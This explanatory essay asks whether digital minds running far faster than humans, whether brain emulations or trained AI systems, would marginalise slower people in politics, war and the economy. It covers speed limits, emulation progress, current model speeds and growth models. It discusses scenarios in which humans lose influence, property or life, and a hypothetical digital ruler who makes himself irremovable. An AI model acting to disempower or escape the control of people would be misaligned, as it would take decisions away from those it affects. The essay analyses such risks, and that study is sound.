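# Would Fast Digital Minds Dominate Politics and War While Slower Humans Are Marginalised?

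## The argument and where it came from

A digital mind is any mind that runs as software, whether it began as a copy of a human brain or as an AI system, and it need not be conscious. Since the 1990s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what would happen if such minds thought hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. One of their political concerns is that voters, legislators and military commanders would still decide at human speed while research, commerce and perhaps war moved at the speed of software. People might then lose their say over the decisions that govern their lives, even if nobody intended this.

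### Emulations and trained AI systems

An emulation, or upload, is a human mind that runs as software. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes making one by scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Engineers would need a good model of the brain's small parts, such as its cells and synapses, and a map of how those parts connect, but not a theory of how they together produce thought. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the task to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as he understands the language it is written in.

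Developers build today's AI systems differently. They start with a large network of adjustable numbers and run an automatic procedure that changes those numbers, using a vast quantity of text and practice problems, until the network's outputs are good. They don't scan a brain, so the finished system isn't a copy of any person. This matters for politics because an emulation of a cautious lawyer should share her caution, memories and loyalties, whereas a trained system has whatever dispositions its training produced. Nobody has yet built an emulation of a human being.

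Both could in principle run faster than a brain, whose pace is fixed by biology, because a faster machine takes a program through the same steps in less time. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the hardware cost of an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range, so its owner could pay for more speed. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, puts the switching speed of current computers about five orders of magnitude below the hard physical limits for ordinary matter, though how much of that gap a mind could use is a separate question.

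### Measuring the speed of a mind

The speed ratio is the number of hours of human thinking that a digital mind does in one hour of clock time. Subjective time, which measures how much thinking a mind does, is calendar time multiplied by this ratio. At a ratio of 1,000, one day contains 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years, and a four-year term of office contains 4,000 subjective years. Hanson calls an emulation at this ratio a "kilo-em". The ratio can also be below one, as with his "milli-em", which runs at a thousandth of human speed and does less than a minute and a half of thinking in a day.

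An emulation's speed ratio is the number of seconds of brain activity it simulates per second of clock time. The ratio is harder to define for a trained AI system, which does not go through the steps of a human brain. One has to compare how long the system and a skilled person would take to do the same task, and the ratio varies by task. Anyone who says that an AI system thinks a hundred times faster than a person should therefore name the task.

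The speed ratio describes one mind, but a society of digital minds would contain many. Serial speed is how fast one mind completes a chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. Throughput is the total thinking that all the minds together do per unit of calendar time. A thousand emulations at human speed have the same throughput as one emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, but they cannot finish a chain of dependent steps any sooner than one person could.

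The distinction comes from computer science, and Sandberg illustrates it with two problems. To add up 1,024 numbers, one processor needs 1,023 additions in a row. Enough processors working side by side can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Extra processors help very little in calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, because each position depends on the one just before it. The critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a task, limits the gain from adding processors. Higher throughput speeds up reading ten thousand comments on a draft law, because the comments can be divided among many readers. A negotiation in which every offer answers the last one has a long critical path, and only serial speed on both sides will make it faster.

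### The argument step by step

With these terms the argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Digital minds will think much faster than humans.
2. Their speed will greatly hasten the development of technology, and with it the rate at which new problems reach governments.
3. Political decisions, which humans make together, will not speed up nearly as much.
4. In war and in economic competition, speed wins.
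5. Therefore slower humans will lose influence over collective decisions, unless something prevents it.

The argument gets from premise 1 to the conclusion in two ways. In the first, which uses premises 2 and 3, humans keep their offices and votes, but by the time a legislature has acted, the situation it meant to deal with is gone. In the second, which uses premise 4, whoever relies on fast minds defeats or outcompetes whoever does not. The second does not require technology in general to accelerate, so a critic who refutes premise 2 still has to answer premise 4.

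Neither route works if the fast minds reliably serve the slow humans. A government with loyal and competent fast minds would suffer much less from the slowness of its own ministers. One of the two main remedies builds on this by giving slower humans delegates, which are fast digital minds that decide or negotiate on their behalf. Delegates target premise 3, because they would let human interests be represented in decisions made at machine speed. The other remedy, a legal limit on how fast digital minds may run, targets premise 1. Fast minds would remain possible, but the law would keep people from running them at full speed. Sandberg considered similar remedies in 2018. He noted that regulators can mandate speed limits, as with proposed delays on stock markets to blunt high-frequency trading, and that governments can automate their routine, well-defined decisions.

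The whole argument is about relative speed. Sandberg starts by observing that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. We notice time mostly through how things change relative to each other, so "speeding up" can only mean that more events of one kind fit between two events of another kind. Suppose that laboratories, parliaments, courts and voters all ran a thousand times faster. Each new technology would then meet as much debate as it does now, and a historian who looked only at the order of events would find nothing odd. The problem comes from the gap in speed between what premises 1 and 2 describe and what premise 3 describes. A speed ratio, whether very high or modest, therefore doesn't by itself show whether there will be a political problem.

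Hanson, in *When Is “Soon”?*, makes the same point with a disease. A cancer that progresses ten times faster than expected need not worry the patient if the search for a cure, and everything else he wants to finish, goes a hundred times faster. The comparison leaves out the speed of the patient's own thinking. If his body and his other affairs speed up but his thinking does not, he will live to see the cure but have little part in choosing it. Biological humans are in this position in the argument, which is why its conclusion covers only those who stay slow and not those who become fast emulations.

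### From uploads to AI

Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* started from a guess that brain emulation would come before anyone could write human-level AI. Writing such an AI might be one of the hardest design tasks there is, in which case computers would match the brain's raw power long before anyone could program them to think. Emulations would then arrive in an economy that still ran on human labour. Most of the essay is about copying. Copies of a trained worker are ready for work at once, so the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and lenders could be found. Wages would fall steeply while total wealth rose.

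Speed played a smaller part in Hanson's argument. He calculated that an upload about 260 times faster than a person might have a body seven millimetres tall, and might live under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day. He expected history to be told from the fast uploads' point of view, because chroniclers care more about wars and discoveries than about how many days have passed. He also explained why speed would become worthwhile only gradually. The first uploads would work among ordinary people and on processes tuned to human speed, where being much faster might not justify the cost of the hardware. Once uploads made up more of the economy, communities that adopted a higher common speed would benefit from it.

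Hanson wrote in 1994 that people who did not want to be copied in large numbers should get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". This is already the argument's conclusion, but he reached it through copying and population growth, without premise 4. He found no clear military implications in an upload transition beyond the risks of sudden change, because he saw cheap soldiers who can be restored from a backup as one more case of cheap labour.

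The idea became a research subject at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Hanson took part in the workshop that led to the roadmap, according to Carboncopies, an organisation that hosts an effort to update it. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated possible arrival dates for the technology and found a significant chance that it would come before 2064. That result assumes that emulation is feasible, and Sandberg warned that it might not be, even in theory.

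In the same year, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced the terms that the debate uses for speed of change. Bostrom asked how long the "takeoff", the passage from human-level machine intelligence to radically superhuman intelligence, would take. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his classes: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The classes are based on how long people need to make decisions. Sandberg explains that society has time for a considered response in a slow takeoff, while a fast one happens too quickly for any human decision. In a moderate takeoff, people may have to rely on responses they prepared in advance. The boundaries are conventions. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord count a takeoff over months as fast and one over years as slow, so an eight-month takeoff would be moderate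 for Bostrom and fast for them.

Takeoff speed and speed ratio are easily confused. Takeoff speed is how quickly machines' abilities change in calendar time, while a speed ratio is how fast a mind runs relative to a human at a given moment. The two interact, since a mind at a ratio of 1,000 would go through about 83 subjective years in one month of a moderate takeoff.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. In his model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. He expected the effort to surge once the system did most of the work of improving itself. The guide's commentary sets out this reasoning in ten steps and argues that it is inadequate, mainly because a project can gain more effort while still being far from able to supply its own inputs better than the rest of the world can. The commentary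 also reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes, which bears directly on premise 2.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world where the typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human, the economy doubles every few weeks, and humans live comfortably on the margins. Yet he lists the belief that fast minds bring fast growth among the "growth myths". He attributes the faster growth to stronger competition and, above all, to factories that can produce labour as quickly as other capital. Hanson has done most to describe a world of fast minds, but he gives little support to premise 2, and his 1994 essay gives none to the military half of premise 4. Because the argument is a composite, each premise needs its own evidence.

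The book also forecast that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while trained systems have advanced a very long way, and attention has moved to them. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* is a late work in the older tradition, and describes digital people who might run thousands or millions of times faster than humans. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the fast minds are AI systems, and the argument depends mostly on premise 3, that AI-driven progress would raise challenges far faster than human institutions were designed to handle, with no room for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

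When the fast minds are trained AI systems rather than people, throughput matters more, because a developer can run very many copies of one system, whatever its serial speed. The reassurance that the fast minds would have familiar motives and living relatives also no longer applies.

### Marginalised, dispossessed or killed

Writers on this subject often conflate three outcomes: being marginalised, being dispossessed and being killed. Marginalised people have little influence on collective decisions, whether or not they keep their lives, rights and property. Dispossessed people lose property or the protection of the law. A wealthy foreigner living in a country where he cannot vote is marginalised in its politics but may be safe.

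The five steps support only the first outcome, marginalisation. Dispossession would also require that fast minds or their owners want what humans have and that the law fails to stop them. Killing would require a motive or a degree of indifference that does not follow from speed alone. The outcomes are still connected, because people without influence are less able to defend the laws that protect them. Marginalisation might also be hard to reverse. Karnofsky's essay describes a hypothetical ruler who reprograms a digital state's virtual environment so that nobody can ever remove him.

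An exchange between Hanson and the philosopher David Chalmers shows why the separation matters. Chalmers worried that machines far more intelligent than people might compete with us for things of value, might not defer to us, and might make our lives less significant. Hanson replied that such a large difference in power makes sense if a single machine suddenly takes over the world, but much less so if civilisation merely changes faster. Even if the next 300 years brought as much change as the last 100,000, he argued, neighbouring generations would still overlap and have roughly comparable power, and they could settle their conflicts as parents and children always have.

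One might object that slow humans would live alongside a great many later generations. Hanson answers with a thought experiment in which a few people from each generation have their brains preserved in plastic and wake at various points over the next thousand generations. He doubts that their presence would make conflict between generations unmanageable. This is a fair answer to the fear that slow humans would be killed or have their property seized, at least where change is gradual and power is spread widely. It is less reassuring about their influence, because someone who wakes a thousand generations late may still have his life and savings but not understand what parliament is voting on.

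## How much faster digital minds could think

Premise 1, that digital minds will think much faster than humans, is a claim about both physics and prices. A mind's top speed depends on how quickly its parts change state and how far signals travel between them. Below that limit, its speed depends on how much its owner will pay. Researchers can measure how fast trained AI systems run, but they can only estimate the speed and price of emulations, because none exist.

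### Neurons and transistors

Neurons are much slower than electronic circuits. Hanson's chapter *Scales*, from *The Age of Em*, notes that a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about ten billion times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, or one million to 300 million times faster.

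An emulation would not gain the whole factor of ten billion, because a computer needs many switching steps to work out what a single neuron does. Hanson supposes that it needs 10,000 cycles of the fastest circuits. Those cycles take 15 billionths of a second, and a neuron's 20 milliseconds is more than a million times as long, so the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. He claims only that quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles, not that anyone has one that emulates a neuron. The speedup also depends heavily on the hardware. On an ordinary processor, which runs at about three billion cycles per second, the same program would run about 6,000 times faster than a brain.

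Even the figure of 6,000 assumes that data reach each processor on time. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the connections between chips, not processing power. Using fairly simple models of neurons, they estimate that a mouse brain needs about a hundred trillion arithmetic operations per second, which one advanced chip can supply. It also needs one to two terabytes of memory, but such a chip holds only 0.288 terabytes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. At the same memory per neuron, simulating it would need at least 4,500 chips, even at the speed of a biological brain.

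### Why very fast minds must be small and local

Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a fast computer has to be compact. If its parts must exchange information within a cycle of length *t*, they can be no farther apart than *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. Sandberg gives this distance as about 30 centimetres for a cycle of a billionth of a second, and 300 nanometres for a femtosecond, which is a million times shorter. Matter can probably hold only about one bit per atom, so this distance also limits how much information the computer can use in each cycle. Making the cycle ten times shorter cuts the volume within reach to a thousandth. Sandberg also estimates that computers made of molecules can change state at most about 10<sup>15</sup> times per second, because faster switching would take more energy than chemical bonds can withstand.

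Distance becomes a problem for an emulation well before that ceiling. If a signal must be able to cross the emulation's hardware in the 20 subjective milliseconds that a neuron takes to react, then at a speed ratio of 1,000 it has 20 microseconds of clock time, enough to travel three kilometres at half the speed of light. At a ratio of a million, it could travel only three metres. A large data centre would be compact enough for the slower emulation, but to build the faster one, engineers would have to pack the equivalent of thousands of today's chips, with their cooling, into a small room.

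Distance also delays communication between minds. Optical fibres carry signals at about 70% of the speed of light, so a signal between two cities 10,000 kilometres apart takes about 0.1 seconds to go there and back. Engineers cannot shorten this delay much. People hardly notice a tenth of a second, but a mind at a ratio of 1,000 would wait 100 subjective seconds for every reply. At a ratio of a million it would wait about 28 subjective hours, so minds this far apart could exchange letters but not hold a conversation. Hanson calculates that emulations at a ratio of 1,000 can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. By the same arithmetic, emulations at a ratio of a million would have to be within 15 metres.

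To a fast mind, the physical world would also be harder to observe and slower to respond. A camera that takes a thousand times as many pictures per second gets a thousandth of the light in each, so random noise may obscure the image. Motors and limbs would take as long to respond as before. Sandberg concludes that fast computation benefits small systems in intense environments more than large systems that deal with weak, uncertain signals. A trading program on an electronic exchange can use nearly all of its extra speed, but a finance ministry must wait for evidence that a recession has begun, however fast its analysts think.

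### The price of speed and Hanson's estimate

Hanson expects the cost of an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed because brains work largely in parallel. At human speed, one processor can simulate many neurons in turn. To double the speed, engineers can give each processor half as many neurons and buy twice as many processors. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson guesses that this works up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, which rises without limit as the speed approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Very slow emulations also cost more than in proportion to their speed, because someone has to pay to store the whole mind however slowly it runs.

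If cost is proportional to speed, an employer pays the same for a given amount of thinking at any speed, and gets it sooner from a faster emulation. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed costs a thousand times as much per hour, but it finishes a subjective year of work in under nine hours. Scarce power or cooling could remove this advantage. In most of the scenarios in Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, an emulation uses far more energy than a brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity production at the time he wrote.

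Hanson argues that emulations would not all run a million times faster than humans, because the machines and people they work with would not keep up. An emulation that operates a machine gains little from thinking much faster than the machine can move, and one that talks to humans all day would run at close to human speed. Emulations that often talk to each other would settle on a common speed. More speed is worth buying in a race between rival projects, or in a negotiation, where the faster mind can out-think the other. It also helps when one fast mind can do a job that several slower ones would have to coordinate, such as writing a large piece of software.

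Hanson estimates that the typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed, based on the length of a career. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said he expects an economy of emulations to double about once a month. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would live through roughly a century in that month, and by then its mind would be too inflexible to compete with younger workers. A much slower emulation's job would change before its career was over, while a much faster one would notice delays when talking to others across the city. In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, Hanson puts the typical speed within a factor of four of 1,000, so between 250 and 4,000. After the early rise from human speed, typical speeds might decline slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

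This estimate depends more on his growth forecast than on hardware. The same reasoning would give a ratio of about 80 if the economy of emulations doubled once a year instead of once a month, and five or six with today's doubling time of about 15 years. Owners could still run emulations faster, but they would need a different reason.

### How close anyone is to a human emulation

Nobody can yet run a human emulation at any speed. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate her style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or say that it could not.

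To build an emulation, researchers need recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a working model that fits both. They have got furthest with small animals. They have complete wiring maps of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and models based on the fly's map correctly predict how some of its feeding and grooming circuits respond. Yet no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each cell fire. In mice, recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and the largest densely mapped piece is one cubic millimetre. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully checked the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

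Mapping a whole mammalian brain looks very expensive but possible. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping the wiring of one mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and having people check the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software has cut the main tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, which brings the cost of checking down to about that of imaging. For a human brain, the images alone would fill more than two zettabytes, about two thousand times as much as for a mouse.

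Recording a mammal's whole brain is harder still, because a living brain can't stay under a microscope for years as dead tissue can. Zanichelli and colleagues expect full recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which they cannot yet do reliably. They also don't know which biological details an emulation can leave out. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which presented the final report in January 2026, gives a more hopeful outlook for animals with fewer than a million neurons. Neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to attempt emulations of fruit flies and young zebrafish, and success would be a first step towards emulating larger brains.

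The speed of the first human emulations will depend partly on which prerequisite arrives last. In Sandberg's simulations, if computing power arrives last, the first emulation takes all the hardware its builders can afford, and a million dollars buys at most one emulation at human speed. If neuroscience arrives last, computers have become cheaper in the meantime, and the same money might buy thousands of emulations or one very fast one. Computing power came last in 56% of his simulated futures and neuroscience in 35%, though he warned that these shares depend heavily on his assumptions.

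Newer evidence suggests that neuroscience may be the last requirement for brain emulation to be met. Large computer clusters have already run simplified simulations at close to the scale of a human brain, but the biological data needed to make them accurate do not exist. If neuroscience does come last, very fast emulations could follow soon after the first one. But an accurate emulation might need far more detail per neuron than those simulations contain, in which case hardware could again be the limit.

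### How fast present AI systems are

Most of today's language models write one token at a time, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second in its strongest setting, though the company's Korean page on the model gives 71. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78.1 for a Chinese model. A few models are much faster. Inception claims 1,009 tokens per second for its Mercury 2, but Artificial Analysis measured about 655, according to AI := Driven (2026), a site that tracks AI releases.

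For comparison, people speak at roughly 150 words a minute, read silently at about 240 and type at about 40.

| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading | Multiple of typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 54–71 | 2,400–3,200 | 16–21 | 10–13 | 61–80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 2,400 | 16 | 10 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 78.1 | 3,500 | 23 | 15 | 88 |
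| Mercury 2 | 655 | 29,500 | 197 | 123 | 737 |

The first three models in the table thus write at least ten times faster than a person can read, but that doesn't mean they think ten times faster. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning about something a person sees at a glance, and a person may think for an hour before typing one line. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in its strongest setting, the model takes more than three minutes to produce the first token of its answer, which is far slower than a human in conversation.

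Measuring how much faster machines are than humans requires times for both on the same task, but the published timings mostly compare models with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated times on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks done by operating a computer. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. These times don't show how fast either model is compared with a human.

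The "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes successfully half the time. People sometimes mistake it for a measure of speed, but two models with the same time horizon can work at very different speeds. If both have a time horizon of eight hours, one might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes and the other in 16 hours, giving speed ratios of 24 and one half. A rising time horizon shows that models can handle longer tasks, but doesn't show how quickly they do them.

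The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how an AI project can be fast even if no single part of it is. The port came to 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with about 50 AI workflows running in parallel. Together they averaged about 34 lines a minute, day and night. Each workflow averaged one line every minute and a half, which a human typist could easily beat, though the average includes time spent on other work, such as testing and correction. At that pace, a single workflow would have needed about 550 days, so most of the speed came from parallel work rather than serial speed. Fifty workflows would have helped much less with deciding whether to port Bun, but porting suits this approach because many files can be translated side by side and the old program shows what the new one should do.

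### Thinking fast and thinking well

Computer chips switch billions of times a second, but leading AI models write only 40 to 60 words a second. Some critics of the idea of very fast AI think this gap will last. Developers can use better hardware either to give faster answers or to run larger models that reason for longer, and customers with hard problems usually want better answers. When GPT-4 came out, it wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, but many people preferred it. On this view, AI systems that run companies or design factories may settle at no more than ten to a hundred times human speed. They might even take longer than a person to make the most important decisions, because quality matters so much.

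The trade-off is visible within a single model, Astra, which lets users set how much effort it puts into a task. Artificial Analysis found that at the lowest setting, Astra takes 3.1 minutes per task and scores 43 on a combined index of knowledge work, coding and science. At the highest setting, it takes 19.2 minutes and scores 57. It also produces about five times as many tokens, so most of the extra time goes into longer reasoning.

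But these figures also support those who expect fast decisions. Going from the lowest setting to the second-lowest adds three and a half minutes and nine points, while going from the second-highest to the highest adds almost ten minutes and only two points. When extra thinking improves the score so little, someone who needs a decision soon loses little by taking the quick one. Against a slower opponent, a quick, adequate answer may be more useful than a better one that takes longer.

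The trade-off is also weaker between one generation of models and the next. In OpenAI's OSWorld tests, Astra completed 72.6% of the work in a little over half the time GPT-5.6 Sol took to complete 65.7%. Users may also be able to pay for speed without changing models, since Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode that runs at about two and a half times its standard speed. Current AI speeds reflect what developers have chosen to build and what customers will pay for, and are far below the physical limits Sandberg describes.

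Even if individual models stay slow, developers can run many copies. Fifty copies can study fifty options at the same time, and another can compare the results. This speeds up a decision if the work can be divided and someone can recognise the best answer. It doesn't help with a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, so the critics may well be right that no single AI system will soon think thousands of times faster than a person. But the political argument requires a much smaller speedup. An AI system that thinks ten times faster than a person could do 40 subjective years of thinking in a four-year term of office.

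## From fast thinking to fast technological progress

Premise 2 is that fast minds will greatly speed up technological progress. But an AI system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for cells to grow and for builders to finish a laboratory. How fast technology advances will depend on how much of research is thinking and how far extra thinking can make up for slow physical work.

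### A century in a decade

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would begin soon after AI systems can together do as much research as all human researchers. To show what such a decade would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, starting in 1925. In this version, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, engineers test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929.

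Their argument starts from two growth rates. Human research effort, which depends on the number of researchers and their productivity, grows by less than 5% a year, and they use 4%. For AI, they multiply two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If developers used both gains to run more copies, the population of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year. That is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate, but comparing percentages overstates the gap. AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so by doubling time AI effort would grow about 80 times as fast.

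Total research effort hardly changes while AI does a small share of it, then jumps. Suppose AI systems did 1% as much research as humans, and their research effort grew 25-fold each year. They would do a quarter as much as humans after one year and more than six times as much after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold growth an underestimate, because developers can also make each model smarter. But they don't expect every trend behind it to last. They estimate that training runs can grow by roughly another 10,000-fold before hitting limits such as the power supply.

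More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work, and the easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more effort. Forethought includes both effects in a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α *S*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>−β</sup>

*S* is total research effort, *A* is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With λ at 0.75, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only about 68%. A β of 2.4 means that the same effort yields steadily less as technology advances.

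If research effort grows by 4% a year, the formula gives steady technological growth of 1.25% a year, which multiplies productivity about 3.5 times in a century. For the same increase to happen in a decade, research effort would first have to jump about 21-fold, to make progress ten times as fast, and then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas became harder to find. In total, it would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade.

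AI research effort grows far more than that even in the paper's conservative scenario. Training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. The formula turns this into more than 300 years of progress. (A later passage of the paper gives ten billion-fold for the conservative case, which does not match fivefold growth.)

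So far the calculation treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories and physical work, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70%, roughly the share of American research spending that goes on labour, and everything else 30%. If physical work doesn't grow at all, thinking has to grow about 7,000-fold by the same method, and they allow for 10,000-fold. Growth in the conservative scenario is a thousand times that. But their formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, so that even a laboratory with a single test tube could reach any rate of discovery if its scientists did enough thinking.

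### Growth by copying workers

Hanson's emulation economy grows even faster, doubling every few weeks or months, but mainly because its factories can make workers as well as machines. Today a firm can build a second factory in a year or two, but the people to staff it take about twenty years to raise and train, so each extra machine adds less to output than the last. Emulations would remove that limit, and the economy would double as often as its factories could reproduce both machines and workers.

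This kind of growth needs no new technology. An economy could double ten times, becoming about a thousand times larger, with the designs it started with. Such growth therefore supports premise 2 only indirectly. A larger economy can pay for more research, and its size creates problems of its own, such as a thousand times as many weapons.

The forecast depends heavily on how quickly factories can copy themselves. Forethought describes a similar expansion driven by robots, and notes that new power plants and high-tech factories now take about one to three years to build. Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in an exceptionally quick ten months. If automated factories needed two years to copy themselves and put three-quarters of their capacity into doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Robots might multiply faster, because one that costs $100,000 and does work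 worth $250,000 a year would pay for itself within six months. A population of fruit flies can double its total mass in less than a week, so physics allows complex machinery to reproduce quickly, but nobody knows how to build factories that can do this.

A shortage of materials could also slow such an expansion. Raising the world's energy supply a hundredfold with today's solar panels would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times what geologists estimate all known and undiscovered deposits contain. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that ordinary rock holds vastly more copper at low concentrations, and that better panels may need less of it. Engineers would still have to develop those mines and panels before the economy could keep doubling.

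### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster part speeds up the whole. Suppose that a share *p* of the work can go *k* times faster and the rest cannot speed up at all. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of laboratory work. If AI does the thinking 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to a little over three days, but the laboratory work still takes a year, so the whole project is only 9.9 times faster. If thinking made up 99% of the project, the project would be 91 times faster.

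| Share that can speed up (*p*) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so by this formula slightly more than nine-tenths of the work would have to speed up enormously. The table also shows that very high speed ratios matter little for premise 2. When 90% of the work can speed up, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9 times, and automating another slow step would raise it more.

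Amdahl's law assumes that every step still has to happen. Researchers with plenty of time to think could change the steps, for example by replacing an experiment with a simulation or running ten experiments in parallel. The dispute over premise 2 is largely about how often they could do this.

### Experiments, trials and construction

The share of slow work varies by field. Forethought expects the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation. It expects smaller gains in drug development and high-energy physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. A trial that follows patients for two years takes at least two years, however fast anyone analyses the results. If a drug took ten years to develop and human trials took six of those years, development would be only 1.7 times faster even if instant thinking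 cut the other four years to nothing.

Better thinking could raise the number of new drugs. Most candidates that enter human trials fail, so a company that chose its candidates more wisely might get several successful drugs from the number of trials that now yields one, even if each drug took as long to develop as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best ones. There would also be strong reasons to move people into laboratory work and, later, to build robots that do it.

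AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how computation can replace experiments. It has predicted more than 200 million structures. Forethought estimates that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. But AlphaFold doesn't predict every property that affects whether a drug works. Researchers still discover some of these through experiments, and a drug designed with AlphaFold's help still has to go through trials.

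MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't hold back the rest. Mathematics and software could advance by a century even if medicine didn't advance at all. But they concede that productivity is harder to add up across the economy, because a sector that becomes very efficient can shrink as a share of it. Farming employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of the country's output. If software became almost free, most spending would go to whatever was still slow, and further gains in software would add little to average productivity. This weakens the economic claim more than the political one, because a century of progress in software and computational biology would give governments plenty to deal with whatever happened to average productivity.

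A footnote to the Forethought paper gives a less favourable model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. Extra researchers first take on tasks that can be done in parallel. Once those run out, adding more researchers helps little, because the remaining experiments must happen in sequence. A ten million-fold increase in research effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, not far above the 15% that a tenfold acceleration requires. The calculation also leaves out the fact that new ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that in this model the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear". In their main formula, the same increase in effort gave more than 300 years of progress, so the result depends as much on the choice of formula as on the growth of AI.

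### More code than software

Software development should be well suited to fast progress, because it needs no laboratories and its AI tools are unusually advanced. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards. The tools ranged from programs that suggest the next few words of code to agents that carry out whole tasks unsupervised.

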